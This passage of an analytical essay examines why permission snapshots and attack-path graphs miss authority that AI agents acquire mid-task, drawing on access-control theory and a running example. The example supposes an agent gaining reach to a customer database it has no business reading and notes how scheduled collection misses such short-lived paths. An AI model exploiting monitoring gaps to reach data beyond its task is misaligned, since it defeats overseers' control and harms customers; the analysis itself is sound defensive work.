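# Static permission snapshots and authority that AI agents acquire at runtime

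## What a permission snapshot records and what an agent acquires later

Organisations keep records of what each account on their computer systems may do, such as read a database, reset passwords or start programs on a shared machine. A permission snapshot is a copy of these records at one moment. Security teams load snapshots into tools that map attack paths, which are the routes an intruder could take from one compromised account to others. The tools use the snapshot to compute what each account could reach. This method suits accounts whose rights change slowly, when an administrator edits a group or an employee changes department.

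Permission snapshots suit AI agents less well. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, calls software tools to carry it out, and chooses the next action based on the result. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that an agent's plan is often incomplete when a user delegates authority to it, because the agent may discover a resource or switch to another tool only after seeing intermediate results. During the task, it can acquire credentials, roles, tools and helpers it did not have at the start. The results a security team computed from a snapshot before the task can therefore be wrong while the task runs.

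### The protection state

Recorded permissions are usually described with the access matrix, which Lampson (1971) devised in *Protection* as a common notation for the many protection mechanisms of existing operating systems. Each row belongs to a subject, which is anything that acts, such as a user or a running program (Lampson calls it a "domain"). Each column belongs to an object, which is anything that needs protecting, such as a file or a terminal. The cell where row s meets column o holds a set of rights M[s, o], such as {read, write}. In Lampson's sample table, one domain owns a file, can read and write it, and has given two other domains the right to read it. Subjects also have columns, so one program can hold rights over another.

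A permission is a right recorded for an account or program. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines the protection state as the arrangement of permissions at a given instant. A snapshot is a copy of the protection state.

The table changes, and Lampson stored the rights to change it in the same cells as the other rights. A domain with "owner" access to an object may add any right over that object to another domain's row. A domain that holds a right with a "copy flag" may pass that right to another domain, and a domain with "control" over another may remove rights from its row. So a copy of the table shows which domains could later alter which cells, but not whether they will.

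### From the table to a graph

One lookup in a permission table shows whether X is allowed to read Y. Finding out whether X can get to Y takes more work, because X may be able to take over something else that is allowed to read Y. Security teams use an attack-path graph for this, a directed graph whose edges mean that control of one node gives control of, or access to, another. The idea is older than the current tools. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) traces it to work by Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik and by Sheyner and colleagues, who derived the edges from explicit preconditions such as a network's configuration.

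SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges*, part of the documentation for the mapping tool BloodHound, gives a typical example of an edge. A service desk group has permission to reset Bob's password without knowing the old one. Whoever controls the group can set a new password, log in as Bob and use all of his rights, so the graph contains an edge from the group to Bob. In SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Graph Theory*, the edge for group membership runs from the user to the group, because members gain the group's privileges but the group gains no control over its members. If the group has full control of a domain (a Windows network under common administration), the graph contains a path from the user to the domain, even though no single edge joins them.

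To build the graph, a program reads the recorded rights and draws an edge for each one that gives control or access. Some rights do so only in combination. For example, two rights together permit an attack called DCSync. BloodHound computes a combined edge for this pair before any search begins, and the separate rights never appear in a path.

The search starts with the set {X}, adds every node to which an edge leads from a member of the set, and repeats until there are no new nodes to add. X can get to Y exactly when Y is in the resulting set, R(X). The algorithm needs to examine each edge only once, so it can handle even large graphs. But the set of edges stays fixed throughout the search, so a finding that X can't get to Y holds only for that set of edges.

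### Permission and authority

The graph chains permissions together, so it already covers more than the table. But it can still miss asking someone as an ordinary way of getting things done.

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do to objects it can access directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can cause, either directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In their example, Alice may read the Unix file /etc/passwd and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, even though the access matrix doesn't give him permission. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), gives an example in which Bob may talk to Alice, Alice may write to the file, and Alice writes whatever text Bob asks for. A snapshot can record the first two facts because they are permissions, but it can't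 record the third, which is a fact about Alice's behaviour.

Permission to send Alice a message need not create an edge, because it does not give the sender control of Alice. This gap matters in practice for agents, because a program that reads requests in ordinary language and acts on many of them can easily end up in Alice's position.

Miller goes on to rank the quantities that an analyst might compute. Current permissions are trivial to look up, but a check that relies on them is unsafe, because it overlooks indirect access. Eventual authority (EA), the authority that Bob will in fact come to have, would make for a safe check, but calculating it is intractable, since it depends on what every program along the way does. The analyst therefore looks for a larger set that is certain to contain it. The topology-based bound (TA) uses only the arrangement of permissions and treats every program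 as hostile. Between the two lies a bound (BA) that takes the known behaviour of some programs into account, so that EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA. If Bob's access to the file is absent from BA or TA, it is absent from EA too. Its presence there proves nothing, and TA in particular rejects many arrangements that are harmless. (Under some rules for changing permissions, even a topology-based bound on future permissions is undecidable.)

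Reachable authority, the authority that a program could come to exercise through some sequence of allowed steps, is close to TA. The definition does not assume that the program will behave well.

### Four kinds of acquisition

An acquisition is any event during a task that adds a credential, role, tool, resource or subagent to what an agent can use. In Miller and Shapiro's model, nobody gets access to an object unless someone who already has access introduces them to it. Similarly, each acquisition by an agent has a source, which is a service or program that already had the authority it passes on. Each kind of acquisition changes the graph differently.

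An agent can acquire authority at runtime by obtaining a short-lived token, a credential that expires by itself. The AWS documentation page *Temporary security credentials in IAM* says that such credentials last from a few minutes to several hours, and that the service generates them on request and does not store them with the user. In the graph, a token adds an edge from the agent to the identity whose rights the token carries, and the edge disappears when the token expires. The permission table need not change. If identity P may read a database, P's entry is the same before, during and after the token's lifetime, but the agent can act as P while the token is valid. A collector that copies only permission records would miss this even if it ran during that time. BloodHound's edge for login sessions is the nearest equivalent, but SpecterOps' *Data Reconciliation and Retention* describes it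 as a sign of patterns of behaviour, not of a session active at an exact moment.

Under just-in-time access, an account receives a role on request for a limited period instead of holding it permanently. This adds an edge from the agent to the role, whose outgoing edges were already in the graph. If the grant is written to the permission records, a collector that runs during that period would find it. How much access the new edge gives depends on the role, and a right to choose the identity under which something runs can give a lot. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that AWS separates permission to launch a virtual machine from permission to pass a particular role to it, and that Google Cloud has a comparable requirement. The same call to create a machine can return one with a narrow read role or one attached to a much broader identity.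 Build services also offer this choice. According to AWS's *serviceRoleOverride*, a request to start a build can name a service role that replaces the one in the project's settings.

**An installed tool** may add no new edge to the graph. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a tool's availability from authorization, and Zhu and Wang leave ordinary installation out of their model unless it creates an external account, a credential or something else with its own rights. But a tool can let an agent exercise a permission that it already had but could not use. For example, a database token is of little use without a program that can connect to the database. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) notes that ordinary directed reachability cannot distinguish prerequisites that are needed together from alternatives, so it uses a hypergraph, in which one edge can start from several nodes. In such a graph,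 installing the client program supplies the missing prerequisite for the edge {token, client program} → database.

When an agent starts a subagent and gives it part of the task, the graph gains a node. Zhou and Zhang note that the subagent can have its own identity and credentials, and that it can keep working after its parent has changed plan. One edge runs from the parent to the subagent it directs, and others run from the subagent to whatever the parent has handed over. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), delegation among agents can branch and merge as well as form a chain, so one subagent may combine what it received from two parents.

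### The running example

A software team uses an agent, A, together with a build service, B. The company also has a customer database, D, which A has no business reading. At 09:00 a collector copies the permissions:

| | Build service B | Role "release" | Identity P | Database D | A's workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | start jobs | request | | | install tools |
| Role "release" | start jobs | | choose as job identity | | |
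| Identity P | | | | read | |

The graph has an edge from "release" to P and another from P to D. It also has an edge from A to B, but the path stops there because A can use the build service without controlling it, and the jobs A can start at this point run under a default identity with no access to D. The mapping tool in the example draws no edge for the right to request a role, since a request gives no authority until someone grants it. The search from A therefore returns only A, its workspace and B, with no path to D.

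| Time | Event | Change in the graph | Is D within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | First collection | | No |
| 09:20 | A receives "release" for 30 minutes | Edge A → "release" | Yes, through a job run as P |
| 09:40 | A starts a job as P and obtains a 60-minute token | Edge A → P | Yes |
| 09:42 | A installs a database client | None, unless the graph has joint prerequisites | Yes, with nothing left to obtain |
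| 09:45 | A hands the token to subagent S | Node S, edges A → S and S → P | Yes, for A and for S |
| 09:50 | The role ends | Edge A → "release" disappears | Yes, through the token |
| 10:40 | The token expires | Edges A → P and S → P disappear | No |
| 09:00, next day | Second collection | | No |

D was within reach for 80 minutes, from 09:20 to 10:40, and neither snapshot shows it. The count starts at 09:20 rather than 09:40 because once A had the role, it could start the job and install the client without further consent from anyone. The role lasted only 30 minutes, but D stayed within reach until 10:40 because the token carries the rights of P, which did not lapse with A's role. If A had waited until 09:49 to start the job, the token would have run until 10:49. The rules allowed every step, and the example leaves open whether A or S ever read any customer records.

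The handover at 09:45 resembles the example of Alice and Bob. If A had deleted its own copy of the token afterwards, it could no longer have acted as P. But S could still have read D and sent A the contents, so A would have kept its authority to read D through S.

A one-day gap between collections is realistic. For Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of accounts and groups, SpecterOps' *Deploy a Tiered SharpHound Enterprise Collector Strategy* recommends collecting structural data once a day, and local groups and sessions every three to six hours. A second collection at noon would also have come too late.

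The 09:00 snapshot was accurate and included most of the route, from "release" to P to D. It lacked only one edge, which a grant added twenty minutes later.

An organisation could respond in several ways. It could recompute the graph as permissions change, so that the edge from A to "release" appears when the grant takes effect. It could compute everything that A might come to hold through any sequence of allowed steps, and so find at 09:00 that A could reach D. It could set a limit before the task starts that excludes D and that no later grant may exceed. It could decide whether to allow each acquisition, such as the role or the token for P. Or it could decide at each use, when A or S presents the token to D, and withdraw authority already granted.

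## The case for recomputing the graph as permissions change

In the running example, the 09:00 graph lacked one edge but had the rest of the route right. Defenders of attack-path graphs take this as a reason to repair them. Without a graph, a reviewer of the role "release" would see that it may choose P as a job identity, and a reviewer of P would see that it may read D, but neither record mentions A. The defenders propose drawing an edge for the ability to acquire something and recomputing the graph whenever a permission changes.

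### Paths that no single permission shows

Kohler (2026), in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, describes a longer chain of the same kind. A build pipeline's identity in an AWS development account cannot administer production, but it can change a function whose role has more rights than the pipeline, which let it take on a deployment role in a different account. That deployment role leads to production. No policy gives development access to production, so a review of the policies one at a time would pass all of them.

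A search over the combined edges finds the chain and shows where to cut it. Removing any edge breaks the chain, and removing an edge that many chains share breaks them all. If the company in the running example revoked the right of "release" to choose P, it would close the route to D for A and for every other account that might later receive the role.

Kohler is chief product officer of SpecterOps, which sells BloodHound Enterprise. He offers the case as a representative scenario and gives no data on how common such chains are. BeyondTrust, a competing vendor, describes similar chains. In one from its *Identity Security Insights 26.05*, a user who administers an application adds a secret to it, signs in as the application and inherits its permissions.

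### An edge for the ability to acquire

In Microsoft Entra, the identity service for Microsoft's cloud, an administrator can make a user eligible for a role instead of assigning it outright. The user then activates the role for a limited time through Privileged Identity Management (PIM). BloodHound has separate edges for active assignments and eligibility. SpecterOps' *AZHasRole* covers active assignments, whether permanent or temporary. SpecterOps' *AZRoleEligible* covers eligibility, and while an eligible user's role is active, the graph contains both edges. A third edge, which SpecterOps' *AZRoleApprover* describes, runs to the role from anyone who may approve its activation.

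Kohler (2025) points out in *BloodHound v8* that these edges let BloodHound report a path through a role that nobody currently holds. It does this partly by changing which accounts count as targets. According to the release notes for version 7.6.0, SpecterOps tags an account as "Tier Zero" (its label for whatever controls the whole environment) if the account is merely eligible for a Tier Zero role. Any path to that account then counts as a finding, and the search need not cross the eligibility edge. It is less clear whether ordinary pathfinding crosses that edge. SpecterOps's published list of traversable edges includes AZHasRole, but AZRoleEligible appears in neither that list nor the list of non-traversable edges.

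The mapping tool in the running example drew no edge for A's right to request "release". If it drew one and let the search follow it, the search from A at 09:00 would return "release", P and D, and the security team would learn of the path twenty minutes before the grant that opens it.

Eligibility edges can produce false reports because they record that A may ask for a role, but not whether the request will succeed. Entra administrators can require multi-factor authentication (MFA), a justification, a ticket number or another person's approval before a role becomes active. Where approval is required, Microsoft gives approvers 24 hours to respond, after which the user has to ask again. Suppose the approver for "release" refuses every request that comes from an agent. A can then never reach D, yet the graph shows the same path as it would for an agent whose requests always succeed. Permission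 records don't capture behaviour such as the approver's refusals or Alice's willingness to write whatever Bob asks for.

An analyst can reduce these false reports by checking the activation conditions, which BloodHound also collects. Kohler's 2025 post ranks PIM configurations, from roles that are always on, through roles that a user can activate without MFA, to roles that require it. The ranking suits the threat he considers, an intruder on someone else's machine who lacks the second factor. It is less useful for assessing agent A, which is the rightful holder of its account and would pass a check that only confirms its identity. For an agent, the approval rule and the choice of approver seem to matter more. SpecterOps warns that an intruder who controls an approver could approve the activation. If the company has delegated approvals to another agent, a path to that agent is as important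 as the path to the role.

Eligibility can also have dates and a scope. Bishop Fox's *IS_RBAC_ELIGIBLE* describes a comparable edge for roles over Azure resources, which stores when the eligibility starts and ends. Scope is easy to get wrong. In version 8.1.0 of BloodHound, SpecterOps fixed a bug that had drawn AZRoleEligible edges for eligibility that did not apply at the directory level. SpecterOps' explanation of its edge mentions users and groups, whereas Bishop Fox's *IS_ROLE_ELIGIBLE* includes service principals, the identities under which programs run, among the possible holders. Agents in Entra have identities of this kind.

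### Agents that act as someone else

SpecterOps extended the approach to Microsoft's agent platforms in July 2026. In *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, Shamir (2026) observes that the identity that invokes an agent is often different from the identity the agent acts as. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the person who makes an agent can let it use their credentials for services such as SharePoint. An employee with few rights can then invoke the agent, and the request reaches the service under the maker's identity.

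The extension splits this into two relationships. One records who may invoke the agent, and the other, AZAgent_ActsAs, runs from the agent to the identity it uses. The path goes from the employee to the agent, then to the agent's maker, and then to whatever the maker can reach in Azure. It does not depend on the employee's own Azure permissions. If the agent requires no sign-in, the same path starts with anyone who has the link. A co-author of the agent can do more than someone who can only invoke it, because a co-author can rewrite its instructions or tools while it still runs on the maker's credentials.

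In the earlier example, the extension draws a path through Alice. This requires a pessimistic assumption about her, because the right to invoke an agent does not include the power to make it do anything. If the maker connected the agent to a single SharePoint list, it may be unable to use most of the maker's rights, whatever the employee types. The maker's whole reach is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the employee might obtain.

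Such an edge must also record the conditions under which it holds. In the running example, build service B can run jobs as P, but only for someone who may choose P. An unconditional edge from B to P would give every account that can start a job a path to D, including A before it had the role. The edge belongs between "release" and P, where the 09:00 graph already had it.

Shamir writes that the extension creates AZAgent_ActsAs only after confirming that the agent does not work "on behalf of" its user, the mode in which it would use the invoking user's own rights. The extension also leaves out several relationships that the collector cannot yet establish reliably, including connection sharing, permission to run a workflow but not edit it, and agents in Azure AI Foundry, another Microsoft platform. This approach avoids false edges but misses some true ones, whereas eligibility edges capture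 more true paths but admit some false ones. The lack of a path in this part of the graph is therefore weak evidence of safety. Kohler described the extension as a preview in July 2026, and neither post gives figures for how many reported paths an attacker could use or how many real ones the extension misses.

The extension also covers blueprints, from which organisations create agent identities in Entra. Datadog Security Labs independently concluded that whoever controls a blueprint controls all its agent identities. The graph represents this with edges from the blueprint to each of its identities, and from each identity to its roles and resources. A user who controls one blueprint could therefore have a path to resources that no record connects with that user.

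### Recomputing when something changes

The second repair is to update the graph as permissions change instead of at the next scheduled collection. Entra writes role activations to an audit log by default, so a program could read the log and add an edge for each grant and remove one for each expiry. Repeating the whole search after every event would give correct answers, but each search of a graph with n nodes and m edges takes time proportional to n + m. An incremental method is designed to redo only the part of the search that the event affects.

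Adding an edge takes little computation. Suppose the program has stored R(A), the set of nodes that A can reach, and a new edge u → v arrives. If u is outside R(A), or v is already inside, the set doesn't change. Otherwise the program adds v and searches onward from there, skipping nodes already in the set. Each node enters the set only once, and the program scans its outgoing edges only then. A long series of additions therefore takes no more total work than one full search of the final graph, plus a constant amount of checking per addition. A tool that keeps such a set for every account does up to n times as much work.

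Removing an edge is harder, because the node at its end may be reachable by another route. When A's role ends at 09:50, the edge to "release" disappears, but D stays in R(A) because the token still connects A to P. An algorithm that drops a node only when its count of incoming edges from nodes in R(A) falls to zero can leave unreachable nodes in the set if the graph has cycles. For example, two groups that are members of each other keep each other's count above zero after the last edge from outside has gone.

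A safer method stores, for each node, the edge through which the search first found it. These edges form a tree. Removing any other edge doesn't change which nodes are reachable, but removing a tree edge cuts off everything below it, and the program has to look for another route to each of those nodes. In the worst case this takes as much work as a full search. Agents make the worst case more likely to recur, since an agent may gain and lose the same broad role many times a day.

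Expiry times let the program avoid some repeat searches, because the service that issues a token or a temporary role normally sets its end time in advance. A route stays open until the first of its edges expires, and a node stays reachable until the last of its routes closes. For D, the route through the role closes at 09:50 and the route through the token at 10:40, so the program stores 10:40 with D. It can then check the clock to tell when D is no longer reachable, and has to search again only if somebody revokes a right early. Additions take somewhat more work, though, because a new edge can make the stored time later for a node already in the set.

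BloodHound has taken a step toward recomputing the graph as permissions change. In version 9.1.0, SpecterOps (2026) changed several edge types so that the software writes only additions and removals, instead of deleting and recreating every edge of the type on each run. Three weeks later, the notes for version 9.2.0 reported a fix for a fault in which the analysis dropped and recreated one type of edge although nothing had changed, so customers could see a problem listed as solved and then as newly discovered (SpecterOps, 2026). Analysis still depends on collection, however. SpecterOps describes a repeating loop that takes in uploaded data and runs a full analysis when collection jobs are waiting for one, so a permission granted between two collections does not trigger an analysis.

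### How often a snapshot catches a short path

If a path is open for w minutes and a collector takes a snapshot every T minutes, starting at a random moment, the probability that it takes at least one snapshot while the path is open is w/T, or 1 if w is at least T. A could reach D for 80 minutes, so a collector that runs once a day, or every 1,440 minutes, would record the path with probability 80/1,440, about 5.6%.

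With hourly collection, a path that stays open for 80 minutes is certain to appear in at least one snapshot, because snapshots are only 60 minutes apart. The first snapshot to show the path comes 30 minutes after it opens on average, and 60 minutes after in the worst case.

These figures assume that the collector records every edge on the path, including the one that the token creates. A collector that copies only permission records can see the path just while A holds the role, which is 30 minutes, and its chances are lower:

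| Method | Chance of catching the 80-minute path | Chance if only the 30-minute role grant is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Collection every 24 hours | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Collection every 7 hours | 19.0% | 7.1% |
| Collection every 3 hours | 44.4% | 16.7% |
| Collection every hour | 100% | 50% |
| Events with a 5-minute delay | 100% | 100% |

An hourly collector that runs on the hour would miss the role, because A held "release" from 09:20 to 09:50, between the 09:00 and 10:00 runs.

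The assumption of random timing is also generous for daily collection. If an agent opened an 80-minute path at an unpredictable time each day, a daily collector would need 13 days to have a better than even chance of catching it at least once. If the agent instead starts at 09:20 every morning and the collector runs at 09:00, the collector never catches it. Varying the collection time would help and take little effort.

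The five-minute delay in the last row is an assumption chosen to show the effect. The path opens at 09:20, appears in the graph at 09:25 and disappears from it at 10:45. The graph is wrong for ten minutes of the day, five after the path opens and five after it closes, and shows the path for 75 of the 80 minutes that it exists. But if the log contains the role and not the token, the graph drops the path at 09:55, even though A can still reach D for another 45 minutes. Recomputing the graph more often does not solve the separate problem of acquisitions that leave no record.

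Even a complete log would leave time for harm. In the example, A waits twenty minutes before it starts the job as P. An agent that started the job at once could obtain the token and the database client and copy the customer records before 09:25. The event-driven graph would then raise an alarm and give investigators a useful record of what had been possible, but it would not have prevented the agent from reading the records.

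### How often current products collect

Published schedules are much closer to the first row of the table than to the last. SpecterOps recommends a daily schedule on the premise that objects in Azure and Active Directory usually change slowly. Even for local groups and sessions, its example is a collection every seven hours. The premise is sensible for employees' accounts but false for an agent that takes on a role for half an hour.

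Microsoft has added a feature to Entra called Drift Detection, which compares the permissions an organisation intended to give with those it has given. Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*, a German trade-press article, says that the feature produces daily reports of excessive and missing permissions. These reports can catch a grant that someone forgot to withdraw, but they are less suited to A's role, which the company granted on purpose and which ended the same morning.

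Arnica's *How often do Jobs run?* shows that a product can mix the two methods. Arnica, which makes security software for code repositories, runs its full collection each morning by default but analyses new code as soon as a developer submits it. BloodHound briefly offered alerts to other systems. The SpecterOps (2026) release summary lists them as new on 8 September and records their withdrawal on 17 September, while the company dealt with feedback. Faster alerts would still have depended on how recent the collected data was.

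Slow collection can also leave roles in the graph after they have ended. According to SpecterOps, BloodHound Enterprise removes an ended role assignment when a later collection picks up the change. If a daily snapshot had run at 09:30, the graph would have kept showing A's role for 23 hours and 40 minutes after it ended. By default, the product also keeps unconfirmed data for seven days so that one failed collection does not erase half the graph. JupiterOne, whose product also keeps a graph of an organisation's systems, retains deleted entries for seven days so that rules that run only once a week can still find them. This does not help with a role that began and ended between two collections, because the graph never contained it.

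### Whether a fresh graph can describe the future

Critics of this approach can accept that the engineering works and still object that a fresh graph describes only the present. At 09:19, a graph with no delay would correctly show that A could not reach D, but a minute later it would be wrong. Collecting data more often reduces how long an outdated answer remains in use, but it gives no advance warning that the answer will change.

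The reply is that an eligibility edge already describes part of the future. At 09:00, A could already request "release", and the graph can contain that fact as easily as any other. The two repairs also make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Eligibility edges provide warnings, some of them false, and events show which of the possible grants have taken effect. A team might use the edges to decide which standing rights to remove and the events to decide which agent to look at now.

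I think the reply succeeds for roles and other rights that an administrator set up in advance, which covers the decisive step in the running example. It works less well for things created during the task. An edge needs a node at each end, and subagent S did not exist at 09:00. This does no harm in the example, because S received only what A already had. If S had started with its own identity and rights that A lacked, even a fully current graph at 09:00, with every eligibility edge, could have missed a path.

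## The case for computing every authority an agent could come to hold

The 09:00 graph had no node for subagent S, but the rules that let A start a subagent already existed, as did the rules for requesting roles and obtaining tokens. An analyst can use those rules to ask which protection states the system could reach through any sequence of allowed steps, and whether A can read D in any of them. If A can't, the company doesn't need to watch for a dangerous grant, because no grant that the rules permit will create a path from A to D.

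The safety problem is whether someone who should not have a given right can ever come to hold it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) first stated it formally in *Protection in Operating Systems* and proved that no algorithm solves it for every system. Much of the later research looks for rules that are simple enough to analyse but still useful.

### Commands that change the access matrix

Harrison and colleagues start from Lampson's access matrix and add a finite set of commands that can change it. A command has parameters, a list of conditions and a body. Each condition requires a certain right to be present in a certain cell. If all the conditions hold, the system carries out the body, a fixed sequence of operations without loops or branches. There are six primitive operations:

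| Operation | Effect on the matrix |
|---|---|
| enter r into (s, o) | adds right r to the cell |
| delete r from (s, o) | removes right r from the cell |
| create subject s | adds an empty row and an empty column |
| create object o | adds an empty column |
| destroy subject s | removes the row and the column |
| destroy object o | removes the column |

In this notation, the step at 09:40, when A starts a job as P, could look like this:

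```
command START_JOB(x, role, service, identity)
  if   member in (x, role)
  and  start-jobs in (role, service)
  and  choose in (role, identity)
  then enter act-as into (x, identity)
end
```

The command with parameters A, "release", B and P has no effect at 09:00, because A is not a member of "release". It works at any time between 09:20 and 09:50. The model does not prescribe the order of commands, so an analysis has to allow for every order. The model also leaves out what programs compute, so it does not distinguish an agent that would never start such a job from one that would start it at once.

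A command leaks a right r if it enters r into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for r if some sequence of commands leads to a leak of r. A leak in this sense is not necessarily a fault, since any useful system lets people share rights.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, object to the words "immediately before" in the definition of a leak. Those words mean that an agent has leaked a right if it loses a role it was always meant to have and then gets it back. They prefer simple safety, the question of whether a right can appear in a cell where it was absent at the start. Simple safety covers only the state of the matrix between commands, so an analyst has to model the start and end of a build job as separate commands. If one command covered the whole job, the analysis would miss a token that lasted only as long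 as the job.

### A computer inside the matrix

The safety problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix. The proof encodes a Turing machine in the matrix. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. For each combination of internal state and symbol, a table specifies what the machine writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves left or right. No algorithm can determine whether every such machine will ever enter its final state.

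Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape with a subject. The first subject owns the second, the second owns the third, and so on, which keeps the cells in order. If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has a right called X over itself. The subject under the head also has a right over itself that represents the machine's state, and the last subject has a right called "end".

Each entry in the machine's table becomes a command. Suppose the machine, on reading X in state q, should write Y, enter state q′ and move left. The command takes two subjects, s and s′. It checks that s owns s′ and that s′ has the rights q and X over itself. It then deletes those two rights, gives s′ the right Y over itself and gives s the right q′ over itself. A move to the right works the same way unless the head is at the last subject. In that case, another command creates a new subject, gives it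 the blank symbol and transfers the "end" right to it.

At most one command can take effect at any moment, so the matrix goes through the same steps as the machine. The right for the final state appears only if the machine enters that state. An algorithm that decides safety would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. (Tripunitara and Li add a check for machines that start in the final state, a case the original proof overlooked.) Harrison and colleagues also encode a universal machine, which can run any other, to show that safety is undecidable even for one particular, fixed set of commands.

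The result doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to deciding whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can decide this for every grammar, but designers have a test that only unambiguous grammars pass. Some unambiguous grammars fail it, but the test is still useful because most programming languages have grammars that pass. Harrison and colleagues could not find an equally useful test for protection systems, and thought finding one would be very difficult.

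### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

The proof needs an unlimited supply of new subjects. Without create commands, only finitely many matrices are possible, and a program could in principle examine them all. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with polynomial memory but probably takes exponential time. A real system can hold only so many accounts, so its safety is decidable, though still hard to decide in general.

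Harrison and colleagues also consider mono-operational systems, in which every command performs a single primitive operation. If the commands are part of the input, deciding whether such a system is unsafe is NP-complete. A leak is quick to verify once found, but no one knows a fast way to find one. For any fixed set of commands, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the matrix.

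A command that creates a subject can't also give it rights, so all new subjects start out alike and one can replace the rest. With g rights, and m subjects and n objects at the start, the shortest sequence that ends in a leak has at most g(m + 1)(n + 1) + 1 commands. For 8 rights, 5 subjects and 6 objects, the limit is 337 commands.

Tripunitara and Li found that Harrison and colleagues were wrong to assume in this argument that an analyst can ignore commands that delete rights. For example, a system might give a subject s the right r over itself and have only two commands, one that deletes r and one that enters it again. This system leaks r under the original definition, but only because r can first be deleted. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the problem remains NP-complete. They also note that the original argument is correct for simple safety.

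Tripunitara and Li found another problem that is more directly relevant to agents. A company usually wants to know whether a particular agent can get a particular right over a particular object, not whether the right can appear anywhere. Harrison and colleagues had tried to reduce a question about one object to the general question, but Tripunitara and Li list five flaws in that reduction. For instance, it fails if the object doesn't exist at the start. They instead reduce the general question to the specific one, which shows that the specific question is undecidable too.

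Mono-operational systems are too limited for an agent like A. Starting S and giving it a token takes at least two operations, one to create S and one to enter the right. A mono-operational system needs a separate command for each, so nothing in the matrix records that S belongs to A, and no rule can let A give tokens only to its own subagents.

### Take-grant

The take-grant model makes the problem tractable by fixing the rules. It represents the protection state as a graph whose edges carry rights, including two special ones, "take" and "grant". Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules:

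- **Take:** if x has "take" over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- **Grant:** if x has "grant" over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- **Create:** x can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up any of its own rights.

These rules let rights move against the direction of an edge. In Snyder's example, a has "grant" over c, and c has a right over b that a lacks. By itself, "grant" only lets a pass rights to c. To get the right over b, a creates a new node d, over which it has both "take" and "grant", and gives c "grant" over d. Then c grants its right over b to d, and a takes that right from d. If c is a subagent and a is its parent, the parent can collect any right the subagent has acquired, as long as the subagent cooperates.

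Among subjects that cooperate, then, the direction of a "take" or "grant" edge does not matter. Snyder calls a group of subjects joined by such edges an island. Any member of an island can obtain any right that another member has. Rights can also cross from one island to another over a bridge, which is a path through passive objects. A bridge consists either of "take" edges that all point the same way or of two runs of "take" edges that point towards each other with one "grant" edge between them.

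To test whether p can acquire a right over q, an analyst looks for a node that already has the right. A chain of islands and bridges must then connect a subject that can take from that node (or is that node) to a subject that can pass rights to p (or is p). Ordinary graph searches can check this in time proportional to the number of nodes and edges. The answer is exact for the model even though the rules allow unlimited new nodes, which serve only as places to leave rights for others to collect.

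In a rough translation of the running example, the right to request "release" and the right to choose P are "take" edges. A takes the right over P from "release" and then takes the right to read D from P.

Snyder also calculates how many subjects must act for a right to pass along a given path. Here the number is one, since A needs nobody else. A path that needs five accounts to cooperate might be less urgent. His analysis of theft covers cases in which nobody who holds a right at the start ever grants it. Theft is possible only if the thief can acquire "take" over a holder. The holder may still help by granting other rights, since, as Snyder notes, it might be tricked into doing so.

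### Policies that other people may change

Take-grant assumes that every subject may do anything the rules allow. A company often knows more, because it controls some of its records and can promise not to change them. *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2005) lets an analyst include this knowledge. Its policies are made up of statements about who belongs to which role. For each role, the analyst specifies whether anyone may add statements and whether anyone may remove them. Roles outside the company's control can change in any way.

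In their policy language, adding a statement can give a role more members but never fewer, so the analyst can find the largest membership a role could have by assuming that people have already made every permitted addition. There are infinitely many such additions, because anyone might become a member. But a policy treats all the people it doesn't mention alike, so one invented member can represent them. The calculation takes time that grows at most with the cube of the policy's size.

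The running example fits into five statements, in which the arrow means "includes":

```
D.read         <-  P.holder
P.holder       <-  release.member
release.member <-  team.requester AND approver.approved
team.requester <-  A
P.holder       <-  P.holder.delegate
```

The last line means that anyone to whom a holder of P delegates becomes a holder too. Suppose the approver may approve anyone, A may delegate to anyone, and the other roles named on the left can't gain statements. The calculation puts both A and the invented member in D.read, so there is no limit on who might read D. Without the last line, only A could read D, so the unlimited access comes from the right to pass the token on, whatever the approver does.

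Li and colleagues consider it unnatural to ask whether a named person could ever get access. In their example, a company restricts a resource to managers and to employees whom managers choose. An outsider called Eve could still get access, because the company might hire her. They find it more useful to ask whether everyone who ever has access will be an employee, and under suitable restrictions the answer is yes. For D, the equivalent question is whether every reader will always belong to a group that the company has cleared for customer data. Such questions can take much longer to answer. They take polynomial time in the simplest version of the language, but are coNP-complete if a role can require membership of two others, and PSPACE-complete if it can include delegates as in the last line above.

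In 1976, Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before the analysis, so that the rights they could share don't make every system look unsafe. Li and colleagues also correct this advice, because deleting a trusted subject disables commands that test its rights, even if an untrusted subject can run them. An analyst who deleted build service B because the company trusts it would disable START_JOB and wrongly conclude that A can't reach D.

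### Roles that exclude each other

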